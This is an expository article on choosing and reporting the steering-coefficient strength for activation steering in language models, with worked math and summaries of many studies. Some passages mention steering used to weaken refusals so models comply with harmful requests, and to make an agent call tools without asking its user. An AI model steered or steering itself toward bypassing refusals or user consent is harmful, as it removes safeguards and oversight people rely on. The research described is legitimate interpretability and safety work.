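# Choosing and reporting the strength of a steering vector

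## The steering coefficient and why it has to be chosen

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations. Adding it to those activations while the model generates text pushes the text toward a concept, such as a topic (weddings), a trait (flattery) or a behavior (refusing requests). The method leaves the model's weights and the prompt unchanged. The steering coefficient is a number that sets how much of the vector is added. The text doesn't visibly change if the coefficient is too small, and becomes incoherent if it is too large. Scores vary considerably between these extremes, so a comparison of two steering methods is also a comparison of two choices of coefficient.

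### Activations and the steering equation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early steering work. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back in, so each token's list is a running total, and a change at layer 15 reaches every later layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations at that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the total into probabilities for the next token.

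Steering makes such a change on purpose. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the update is

h ← h + αv

where h is the activation of one token at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, a list of the same length, and α is the steering coefficient, a single number. Other papers write λ or c for α, and call it a multiplier, a factor or a strength.

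The usual way to get v is difference-in-means, which *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls the most widely used method. A researcher collects texts that show the concept and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al. 2024) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One copy of the question ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no", and the activations come from the position of that letter. The copies are otherwise identical, so subtracting the activations cancels most of what is unrelated to the concept.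 *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several other methods, including using a single pair of prompts and taking the first principal component of the activation differences, but chooses difference-in-means as simple and well supported.

In this recipe, α measures how far an activation moves, in multiples of the gap between μ₋, the average without the concept, and μ₊, the average with it. Adding v to an activation at μ₋ moves it to μ₊. Adding 10v instead moves it nine gap-lengths past μ₊, probably into a region that ordinary text seldom reaches. This interpretation holds only if v keeps its original length, and some studies rescale it first. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) rescales v to length 1, so α there is the distance moved.

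The coefficient can also be negative, which subtracts the vector and should push the text away from the concept. Panickssery's team asked Llama 2 7B about eating only dessert at every meal. With a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model called this a great idea at α = 2 and declined to recommend it at α = −2. Their multiple-choice results on the 13B model were less consistent. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, the average probability of the answer matching the behavior was 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83 at α = −1, 0 and +1. For sycophancy it was 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector did not increase sycophancy.

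The equation also doesn't specify which token positions the vector is added at, so the same α can mean adding it once or several hundred times. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) adds it only at the last token position.

### Adding and clamping

Adding moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. Clamping sets the component along a direction to a fixed value instead. If u is a direction of length 1, the component of h along u is the dot product h·u, and clamping it to a value c means

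h ← h + (c − h·u)u

Suppose two tokens have components of 1 and 6 along the steering direction. Adding 5 takes them to 6 and 11. Clamping to 5 puts both at 5, which raises the first and lowers the second. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats it as a major limitation of adding that the update does not depend on how much of the behavior is already present in a given context, so α alone does not determine how the model behaves afterward.

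Clamping is common in work with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break activations down into a large set of candidate concepts, or features. In a public example, *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic turned up the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the research behind it, in which the researchers set a feature to a multiple of the highest value it normally takes.

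Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared adding with clamping in the *AXBENCH* benchmark by steering two Gemma-2 models toward 500 concepts per setting with autoencoder features. Adding averaged 0.165 on their overall score, which runs from 0 to 2, and clamping averaged 0.088, though clamping came much closer on the larger model. They also noticed that small clamping values affected the output much as large ones did, which they call an odd trend. Clamping a feature to zero still has an effect, because it removes the feature wherever it was active, whereas adding with α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. From here on, "steering" means adding unless otherwise stated.

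### Behavior scores and quality scores

A study needs at least two measurements to judge a coefficient. One is a behavior score, which measures how strongly the output shows the concept. For example, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10 for how much of the behavior they displayed.

A quality score measures something that steering should leave intact. The same team used MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge in 57 subjects, recast as two-option questions. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering, and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the various vectors at α = 1 or −1. They report no significant effect. That seems fair for most of the vectors, but guessing would score 0.5, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

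Some studies fold both kinds of score into one. In AxBench a second language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on three things: how well the response incorporates the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The AxBench overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give an overall score of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 1.0, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.5. (A single response cannot get 0.5, but the number makes the arithmetic easy.) The harmonic mean is used because a weak rating lowers the score much more than it would in an ordinary average, and neither an unreadable response full of bridges nor a fluent one with no bridge in it should score well.

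Wu and colleagues print sample responses that show the score at work. The instruction is to explain natural selection, and the concept is positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. With a trained steering vector at a factor of 0.2, the model explained natural selection through children on a playground. The ratings were 0 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the overall score is 0. At 1.0 the response became a vibrant meadow full of graceful birds, with ratings of 1, 1 and 2 and an overall score of 1.2. At 1.2, the next value they tried, it was all picnics and laughter and had lost natural selection altogether. (The ratings printed beside that last response repeat those for 0.2 and do not fit the text, so they are probably a copying slip.)

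### Sweeps and operating points

An operating point is the pair of scores that one coefficient produces. A sweep runs the same evaluation at a series of coefficients and yields one operating point for each.

A small sweep in *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) shows why both scores matter. The paper steers a model between two opposed values, self-direction and security, over ten-turn conversations. The behavior score comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations which value the model leans toward, with negative numbers meaning security. The quality score is a coherence rating from 0 to 100. When both the steering and a simulated user pushed Llama-3.1-8B toward security, coherence was 90.3 at α = 3. At α = 4 the behavior score was −0.33 and coherence was 28.5, and at α = 5 they were −0.35 and 11.6. Going from α = 4 to α = 5 therefore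 barely changed behavior but cut coherence by more than half. The damage also depended on the direction of steering, since steering toward self-direction at α = 4 left coherence at about 90.

Sweeps have been part of the method from the start. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built vectors from single pairs of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and called α the injection coefficient. They ran a simple grid search, usually over coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers 6 to 24. Among the failures they list is a wedding vector at +100, where GPT-2-XL still wrote about weddings but produced phrases like "I don't know what i n the being of it". Panickssery and colleagues first swept the layers at multipliers of 1 and −1, then tried a range of multipliers at the best layer. Both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text worse at larger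 multipliers, so Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range. They concede that choosing the layer first may have skewed their choice, because different layers may need different multipliers.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) searches for the layer and the coefficient together. It tries α = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 at each of 22 layers, which makes 110 steered runs for every behavior, plus the unsteered model at α = 0. It chooses the layer and coefficient on 50 validation questions (the selection set) and reports accuracy on 50 others (the test set). The best score among 110 runs is partly luck, since a single answer out of 50 changes accuracy by 0.02, and only fresh questions can show how much. However, multiple-choice accuracy measures only the behavior. The model answers with one letter, so the test can't detect damage to its prose, and a coefficient that scores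 best on such questions may still be far too large for open-ended text.

### Why prompts and fine-tuned models have no coefficient

Studies usually compare steering with prompting, where the model is instructed to express the concept, and with fine-tuning, where further training changes the weights. Neither normally has a strength setting like the steering coefficient. Turner and colleagues write that activation additions "can be continuously weighted, while prompts are discrete", meaning that a token is either in the prompt or not. A prompt can be worded more firmly or more mildly, and one of the prompting methods that Liscio and colleagues tested has two grades of reminder, but researchers can't raise a prompt's strength by 0.1. Fine-tuning has settings such as the learning rate, but they apply during training, which produces one model with one operating point.

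Having to choose a coefficient makes comparisons with other methods uneven. In AxBench, each steering method gets 14 factors to choose from for every concept, while prompting and fine-tuning get a single scored generation per test instruction. Prompting still had a higher average overall score, 0.894 against 0.239 for difference-in-means. Where the gap is smaller, the search for α could decide the result, because a careless search understates how well steering works and a search on the test questions overstates it.

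### What a study has to decide

Papers measure the steering coefficient in different units, so a value from one paper can't be used in another without conversion. For Hundia and colleagues, a coefficient of 2 means twice the difference between two averages, while in AxBench a factor of 2 means twice the largest activation found for the concept. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) measures the added vector relative to the typical length of the activations and tries eight values between 0.05 and 0.5 at each of 28 layers, for a total of 224 settings.

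Then the study needs a rule for picking one value from the sweep. AxBench takes the factor with the highest overall score. Liscio and colleagues take the smallest α with a clear effect, which they call "a convention, not an optimum". *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the coefficient at which coherence reaches a target and compares methods there. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) sometimes rejects the coefficient with the best main score because of its side effects.

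Researchers must report whether they applied the rule to the same prompts they used for the reported score. They must also decide how widely one choice applies. AxBench picks a separate factor for each concept, whereas Liscio's team uses one α per model for both directions and both of its activation methods. Turner and colleagues thought good settings were stable enough in practice that users wouldn't need a new sweep each time. Hundia and colleagues disagree, at least about layers, because the best layer often changes with the behavior and the model, so users have to repeat the search.

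A report can give the score at the chosen coefficient or the results at every coefficient in the sweep. Wu and colleagues give both, with a table of one overall score per method and layer and a plot of concept ratings against instruction ratings as the factor changes. A reader can rank the methods from the table, but needs the plot to see how much instruction relevance is lost in reaching each method's concept score.

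## How output changes as the coefficient grows

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early sweep over many concepts. Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 autoencoder features related to social bias and politics, at nine factors between −20 and 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU. The results followed the usual pattern, with accuracy highest between −5 and 5 and dropping sharply outside that range. The researchers called the range a sweet spot and were surprised that all 29 features shared it. The limits of this range are approximate, because the team tested only nine factors and estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question. Steering within the range still had side effects. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%.

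Taimeskhanov and colleagues partly explain why such a range exists, which the Anthropic researchers don't do. They derive the effect of α from a simplified language model, then check the predictions on real models.

### The simplified model

In the unconstrained features model, each context (the text so far) has its own list of numbers h, which training can set freely. The model has no attention or normalization. A matrix W turns h into one score per token, called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probabilities of the next token.

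In the training data, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. In the paper's example, the concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. A token z has probability a_z after a context of its own concept and a smaller probability b_z after any other context. The proofs also assume the trained model reproduces these probabilities perfectly.

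The steering vector v is the difference in means between a set P of contexts with the target concept and an equally large set N without it. W is linear, so adding αv to h adds α times a fixed amount to each token's logit: its average logit over P minus its average logit over N. In a perfectly trained model, logits are log probabilities plus a constant for each context, and the constants cancel when the probabilities are computed. What remains is

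M(z) = (average of log p(z | context) over P) − (average of log p(z | context) over N)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the log-odds of the token. If "happy" has probability 0.02 after every joyful context and 0.005 after every other context, its M is log 4, or about 1.39. Adding αM(z) to a logit multiplies its exponential by exp(αM(z)), so the steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

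where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Before the division, steering multiplies the probability of "happy" by 4 at α = 1 and by 16 at α = 2. Under the assumptions about the data, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. A is off-target, with probability 0.6 and M = 0. B and C belong to the target concept, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and M = 1 and M = 2. At α = 1 the weights are 0.6, 0.3e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing by their sum, 2.154, gives new probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

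| α | A | B | C | B + C | Rise in cross-entropy | 0.225α² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 2.35 | 2.03 |

B's probability rises and then falls, although B belongs to the target concept. The derivative of the steered probability with respect to α is p_α(z)·(M(z) − M̄), where M̄ is the average of M under the current steered probabilities, so a token gains probability as long as its M is above this average. Increasing α moves probability toward tokens with high M, which raises the average, here from 0.5 toward 2. The average reaches B's M of 1 at α ≈ 0.90, where B's probability peaks at 0.38. C has the highest M and gains probability throughout, while A has the lowest and loses it throughout.

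In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, almost all are in B's position, so the probabilities of most tokens rise, peak and fall. Tokens with lower M peak earlier, so every off-target token peaks before any target token. If an off-target token peaks at a negative α, its probability only falls as α grows from zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a range of α where off-target tokens are becoming less likely, target tokens are still becoming more likely, and the probability isn't yet concentrated on a few words.

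The target concept as a whole never declines. B and C together go from 0.40 to 0.72, 0.93 and 0.99. The log-odds of the whole concept, log(p/(1 − p)) for its total probability p, increase at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. If that rate were constant, the concept's probability would follow an exact sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. In the example the rate grows from 1.25 toward 2, which distorts the S without ever turning it downward. Other concepts mostly lose out. If a concept contains neither a token with the highest M nor one with the lowest, the theorem's formula sends its probability to zero at large α. (The paper's own gloss on the theorem has it returning to its unsteered value, which doesn't match the formula.)

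### What steering costs near zero

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure quality by cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better, and perplexity, a common measure of fluency, is the exponential of it. In the example the actual tokens still occur with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so steering raises cross-entropy by

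ΔCE(α) = log Σ p(z)·exp(αM(z)) − α·E[M]

where E[M] is the unsteered average of M. The first derivative is the steered average of M minus the unsteered average, which is zero at α = 0. The second derivative is the variance of M. From the numbers above,

- E[M] = 0.3·1 + 0.1·2 = 0.5
- E[M²] = 0.3·1 + 0.1·4 = 0.7
- Var(M) = 0.7 − 0.5² = 0.45

and so ΔCE ≈ ½·0.45·α² = 0.225α². With many contexts, the theorem averages the variance over them. The last two columns of the table show that the approximation is already 16% too low at α = 1, and the theorem only claims it close to zero.

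A more general version of this result does not assume concepts or perfect training. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, to compare the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities. For small interventions, the leading term of this divergence is half the variance of the change in the logits.

Comparing the change in behavior with the increase in cross-entropy gives a usable range for α. Near zero, the change in behavior is proportional to α and the increase in cross-entropy is proportional to α². In the example, going from α = 0 to 0.1 raises the target concept from 0.40 to 0.43 and cross-entropy by 0.002. Going from 0 to 1 raises the target concept by 0.32 and cross-entropy by 0.27, whereas going from 2 to 3 raises the target concept by only 0.06 and cross-entropy by 1.24.

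The lower edge of the range has a different cause. A small coefficient may change token probabilities without changing the text enough for a reader or a judge model to notice. Behavior scores usually come from sampled text, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that concept tokens can become several times more likely and still be too rare to appear in it.

### Very large coefficients

In the simplified model the cost grows without limit. Once C has nearly all the probability, cross-entropy in the example rises by about 1.5 for each unit of α. In a real transformer it levels off, because of layer normalization, a step that rescales each token's activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. One common form is

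LN(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

times a learned weight for each entry, where d is the number of entries and ‖h‖ is the length of h.

Suppose the original activation has length 100 and αv has length 10,000. The original then makes up about 1% of the sum, and normalization keeps that proportion. Later layers receive only normalized inputs, so what they add stays bounded while αv keeps growing. As α goes to infinity, the final logits approach W·LN(v), which doesn't depend on the prompt, so the next-token probabilities approach the same values whatever the user asked. As α goes to negative infinity, the logits approach W·LN(−v) instead.

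When the coefficient is very large, the words that remain likely are often still related to the concept. At α = 200, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten likeliest next tokens for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for math. Similarly, Turner and colleagues got incoherent text about weddings from GPT-2-XL at a coefficient of +100. Such output could score highly on a metric that only checks for concept words.

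Output can break down suddenly before it reaches the limit. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports an almost immediate collapse when steering with single neurons, based on tests of 24 random neurons in each of six models. It predicts a steering budget for each neuron from the model's weights and one unsteered run, and detects collapse by looking for repeated word pairs. On average, the five Qwen and Llama models collapsed at 1.37 to 1.65 times the budget, but Gemma-3 collapsed at 0.31 times. The proposed explanation, which is close to the argument from normalization, is that the added direction abruptly comes to dominate the activation. These multiples probably don't carry over to difference-in-means vectors, since the tests used single neurons.

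### Tests on eleven models and twelve concepts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models. The models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The twelve concepts were mostly character traits, such as joy, evil, lying and sycophancy, plus the topics math, coding and medicine. They computed each vector from 500 generated texts showing the concept and, in the main experiments, 500 texts that the model wrote from an empty prompt.

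They found that individual tokens rose and fell in probability across models and concepts. Each plot follows the eight tokens that are most likely at the largest coefficient, usually 200, so it clearly shows concept words overtaking one another but shows little about tokens that peaked early and vanished. The results contradicted one detail of the theory, because when they steered at a middle layer, the tokens that eventually dominated were generally not those with the most extreme M, although at the last layer they were.

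The curves of cross-entropy against the coefficient, measured on a million tokens of web text, were U-shaped around zero and flat at large coefficients, as predicted. Steering toward evil also lowered MMLU scores.

The predicted sigmoid matched the results less well, and the appendix describes the prediction as "more often true than false". For each coefficient, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and steering toward lying gave messier curves than steering toward joy. Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. In the case they examined, a small Gemma model steered toward evil, the judge had been counting words like "cold" and "sad" as evil at low coefficients, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of the early bump. In other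 cases, the most likely token over part of the coefficient range was a dash or a period, and the text degenerated.

Real text violates the assumptions behind the proofs. A single context can be about both a wedding and a lawsuit, and no fixed set of words marks lying. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge this and show that most of their results require only that M be positive for target tokens and not for others. That condition seems plausible for joy, which has its own vocabulary, but much less so for lying.

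Perfect training matters mainly for how steering affects cross-entropy, because it makes the slope of cross-entropy exactly zero at α = 0. If a model's predictions differ a little from the data, the slope generally isn't zero, and a small step in one direction would improve the model. So the claim that steering always hurts is strictly true only of a perfect model, though the measured curves suggest it is close to true of real ones.

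Cross-entropy is also a narrow measure of quality. In the three-token example, the entire increase in cross-entropy at α = 1 comes from making B and C more likely, which was the purpose of steering. Steering a model toward fluent, cheerful and correct answers would raise cross-entropy in the same way. Loss on web text also doesn't measure whether a steered model still follows instructions.

### Sweeps that don't follow the sigmoid

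The results in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) look quite different from the predicted curve. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. The trait score rose, peaked at a low to moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at large coefficients.

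Differences in judging probably account for much of the disagreement. The judge in the eleven-model tests was told to accept any word linked to the concept "even if it does not make sense". Bas and Novak had their judge apply a separate rubric to each trait, and a string of repeated words shows little personality, so their behavior score falls when quality collapses, even if the underlying preference for the concept doesn't weaken.

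In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to separate preference from quality. For each question they prepare two matching answers, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite. They measure preference by the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. They measure utility, their term for the ability to give a valid answer at all, by the sum of the two probabilities. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference changed in proportion to the coefficient at first, then stopped being proportional, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest when the coefficient was near zero and fell as it moved away in either direction. A model that switched to a different but equally good answer would also lose utility on this measure. Xu, Wu and colleagues got similar curves when they scaled the weight changes from fine-tuning, so the pattern isn't peculiar to steering vectors.

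They propose that training keeps ordinary activations in a limited region, and that the later layers can decode only activations in or near it. A small step changes the preference while staying close to the region, but a large step leaves it. They represent this with a validity factor D, which is near 1 close to the region and shrinks with distance. They model preference as a linear function of the coefficient, multiplied by D, and utility as a constant multiplied by D, with an offset added to each. The fitted curves explain over 95% of the variance in most settings. This supports their explanation less than the figure suggests, because D alone has six adjustable parameters, and a formula that flexible could fit most smooth curves of this kind. The layer-normalization argument also predicts damage at large coefficients, and the fits don't distinguish between the two explanations.

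Other sweeps are harder to fit to a single curve. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen 3.5 model acting as an agent, with 50 scenarios for each setting. A vector for autonomy raised the number of tool calls the agent made without asking the user from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario at α = 2, but above α = 5 the agent made no tool calls. A vector for eagerness to use tools had the opposite of the intended effect at α = 2, where the share of scenarios without a tool call rose from 38% unsteered to 58%. At α = 3 that share fell to 26%, and the agent averaged 4.26 calls, nearly all of them web searches. Vectors for persistence and for risk-taking only suppressed behavior. Yap calls the tool-use result a "phase transition", which is a strong term given that most of these curves rest on only three coefficients.

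The size of the change to the activations helps predict when a model breaks, but imperfectly. In experiments that switch a model's output from English to Chinese, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) finds that many effective settings change the activation by a modest fraction of its length, and that larger changes are more often unstable. But Yap's tool-use vector left 74% of scenarios coherent at 12.8 times the typical size of the activations, while the deference vector stopped all tool calls at 10.2 times. Yap concludes that direction matters as well as size. The two vectors also act at different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

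The effect of raising the coefficient also depends on the quality of the vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher coefficients and broke down later. They also report that personality traits peak lower and fade earlier than personas such as pirates. But elsewhere in the paper, personality traits have a much higher average score than personas (90.8 against 67.1), so this ranking is uncertain.

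### Why the usable range moves with the prompt

The steering formula multiplies the probabilities that the prompt produces. Suppose the three tokens and M stay the same, but a new prompt makes the concept less likely, with base probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The target concept now reaches a probability of one half at α ≈ 1.61, compared with 0.32 for the original prompt, and B peaks at α = 1.90 instead of 0.90. When the concept's probability is one half, cross-entropy has risen by 0.39 for the new prompt and 0.024 for the original, a difference of about sixteen times. When a prompt makes the concept less likely, reaching the same concept probability therefore takes a larger coefficient and raises cross-entropy more.

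Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured this shift. They asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about personas such as a narcissist, and varied both the steering coefficient and the number of example answers in the prompt, up to 128. Their model for the log-odds of an answer that matches the persona is

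log-odds = aα + b + γNᵏ

where N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial leaning, and a, γ and k are fitted constants, with k below 1 because each further example adds less. Steering and examples add to the same total, so either can substitute for the other. If a persona starts at log-odds of −4 and each unit of α adds 2, for instance, the model switches sides at α = 2. If examples in the prompt have already added 2, it switches at α = 1.

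The predictions for coefficients left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities across five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes to change the model's answer at a given coefficient, with a correlation of 0.97. Near this tipping point, a slight change in the coefficient or the number of examples can change the answer, so a coefficient that has little effect with a short prompt may have a large effect with a long one.

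The relationship is linear in α only over a limited range, from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Bigelow and colleagues think it breaks down outside that range because the activations leave the region where the concept is defined. They fitted the formula to averages over many questions, and individual prompts vary around those averages. Steering had no clear effect on one model, phi-4-mini.

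A single coefficient will therefore be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues reach the same conclusion because each token's peak depends on the context, and they suggest adapting α to the prompt. When a study does use one value, a sweep on prompts that already lean toward the concept will underestimate the coefficient needed on neutral ones.

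## Units, range and spacing of a sweep

To interpret a steering strength such as α = 2, a reader needs to know the length of the steering vector v and the length of the activations at the chosen layer. Doubling v and halving α produces exactly the same outputs, so how far an activation moves depends on both α and the length of v. How much that movement matters depends on the activation's own length. Moving an activation by 16 is a drastic change if its length is 20 and a slight one if its length is 1,000.

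### Four units for one intervention

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector, and v̂ is the same vector rescaled to length 1. In this example, ‖v‖ is 8, a typical activation has length 100, and the largest component along v̂ in a sample of text is m = 20. The table expresses the same push, of length 16, in the four units that studies commonly use.

| Unit | Update | Value for a push of 16 |
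|---|---|---|
| Multiples of the original vector | h + αv | α = 16/8 = 2 |
| Absolute distance | h + αv̂ | α = 16 |
| AxBench factor | h + f·m·v̂ | f = 16/20 = 0.8 |
| Fraction of the activation's length | h + ρ‖h‖v̂ | ρ = 16/100 = 0.16 |

AxBench multiplies its steering factor by the maximal activation m, the largest dot product between v̂ and any token's activation in the benchmark's concept-detection data. A factor of 1 raises a token with no component along v̂ to the highest level that the concept reaches in that data. A single unusual token can determine m, and m is measured from zero rather than from the level of ordinary text. If ordinary tokens have components around 15 and the maximum is 20, a factor of 1 adds 20, although the gap is only 5.

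For autoencoder features, Wu and colleagues took m from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, and then repeated the experiment with m computed from their own data. The average overall score was 0.165 with Neuronpedia's m and 0.152 with their own, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is expected when each concept has its own search, because changing m only scales the 14 factors up or down.

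However, factors aren't comparable across methods. In the natural-selection example, an autoencoder feature at a factor of 4.0 got the same ratings as the trained vector at the same layer with a factor of 1.0.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) use the fourth unit, ρ, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, which compares ways of computing steering vectors on three models. ρ is the size of the push as a fraction of the token's activation length. At ρ = 0.16, a token of length 100 moves by 16 and a token of length 400 by 64. Activation lengths vary a lot with depth and between model families, so they argue that a fixed α would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. They sweep ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Four of their methods share the code that applies the push and differ only in the vector, so a given ρ produces a push of the same size in all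 four.

This unit transfers better because layer normalization discards length, so the effect on later layers depends on how far the activation turns. If an activation h is perpendicular to v̂, adding ρ‖h‖v̂ turns it by arctan ρ, which is 9° for ρ = 0.16 and 45° for ρ = 1. Xenos and colleagues write that ρ has the same meaning at every layer and in every model. This is true of the angle, but a 9° turn can still change one model's output more than another's.

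### The same coefficient in two models

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge can reduce sycophancy. It rescales every vector to length 1, so α is an absolute distance, and steers at a middle layer. The grid for Gemma 2 27B is 0, ±500, ±1000, ±2000 and ±5000. The values for Qwen 3 32B are ten times smaller, up to ±500, because Qwen's activations at that layer are shorter. Tuning on separate questions selected +2000 on Gemma and +200 on Qwen for the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate vectors.

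In their control experiments without the rescaling, random vectors at +2000 barely changed sycophancy on Gemma, but a random vector at +2000 on Qwen produced repetitive non-answers to simple factual claims.

Using coefficients ten times smaller on Qwen than on Gemma didn't make the two grids equivalent. Kelkar and colleagues measure sycophancy as the log-probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer. Ten random vectors lowered this score by an average of 0.15 on Gemma at +2000 and 0.76 on Qwen at +200, with a wide spread between vectors. Qwen was more sycophantic before steering (84% of answers against 59.7%), so its score had more room to fall, and the difference doesn't measure sensitivity alone. Still, part of the role vectors' effect on Qwen may come from the size of the push rather than its direction. Running a few random vectors at the same coefficient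 takes little compute and shows how large a push is, whatever its units.

### Matching methods by angle

Some methods don't add a vector, so none of the four units applies to them. Xenos and colleagues test two baselines that interpolate between the original activation and an edited version, with a weight from 0 to 1, and a third that rotates the activation by an angle. They sweep each control over its own range and don't try to equate them.

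Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, do try, in experiments that steer models into complying with harmful requests. Their common control is an angle θ between 0° and 180°. One of their methods, Slerp, rotates an activation toward the steering direction d without changing its length. For an activation of length 1, the result is

x = cos θ · d + sin θ · u

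where u is the part of the original activation perpendicular to d, rescaled to length 1. Their own method, COAST, aims for the same cosine with d but looks for the activation that disturbs other features least.

In this formula θ is the final angle to d, so matching holds the alignment constant and lets the size of the change vary. When θ = 45°, an activation that starts 85° from d turns by 40°, and one that starts 60° from d turns by 15°.

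In the experiments, even the final angle can differ considerably between tokens and methods at the same value on the horizontal axis. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the target cosine by the size of the token's original cosine, to avoid large rotations of tokens that have little to do with the concept. A token with a cosine of 0.1 starts at 84°. At a nominal θ of 60°, its target cosine is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 87°, so it turns by only 3°. Angular Steering, another method they compare, rotates only the part of the activation that lies in a fixed plane. If that part has a fifth of the activation's length, rotating it all the way to d gives the whole activation a cosine of just 0.2, or an angle of 78°.

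Nguyen and colleagues leave plain vector addition out of the matching and sweep its coefficient from −10 to 10 in steps of 1. Addition can reach a chosen angle too, with

α = ‖h⊥‖/tan θ − h·d

where h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to d. An activation of length 100 with a component of 10 along d needs α ≈ 7.5 to reach 80° and α ≈ 89.5 to reach 45°. Every token would need its own α, which is a different method from adding one fixed vector.

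### Matching methods by their effect on the output

A study can equate changes to the output probabilities instead of changes to the activations. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) does this with the KL divergence from the unsteered model. The paper steers networks that choose actions in a small gridworld, chess and simulated football, not language models. These networks also produce a probability for each option, so the same calculation applies to next-token probabilities.

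For a small push, half the variance of the change in the logits again approximates the divergence:

KL ≈ ½α² · vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher matrix and vᵀFv measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a push along v. Setting this equal to a budget ε gives the coefficient directly:

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

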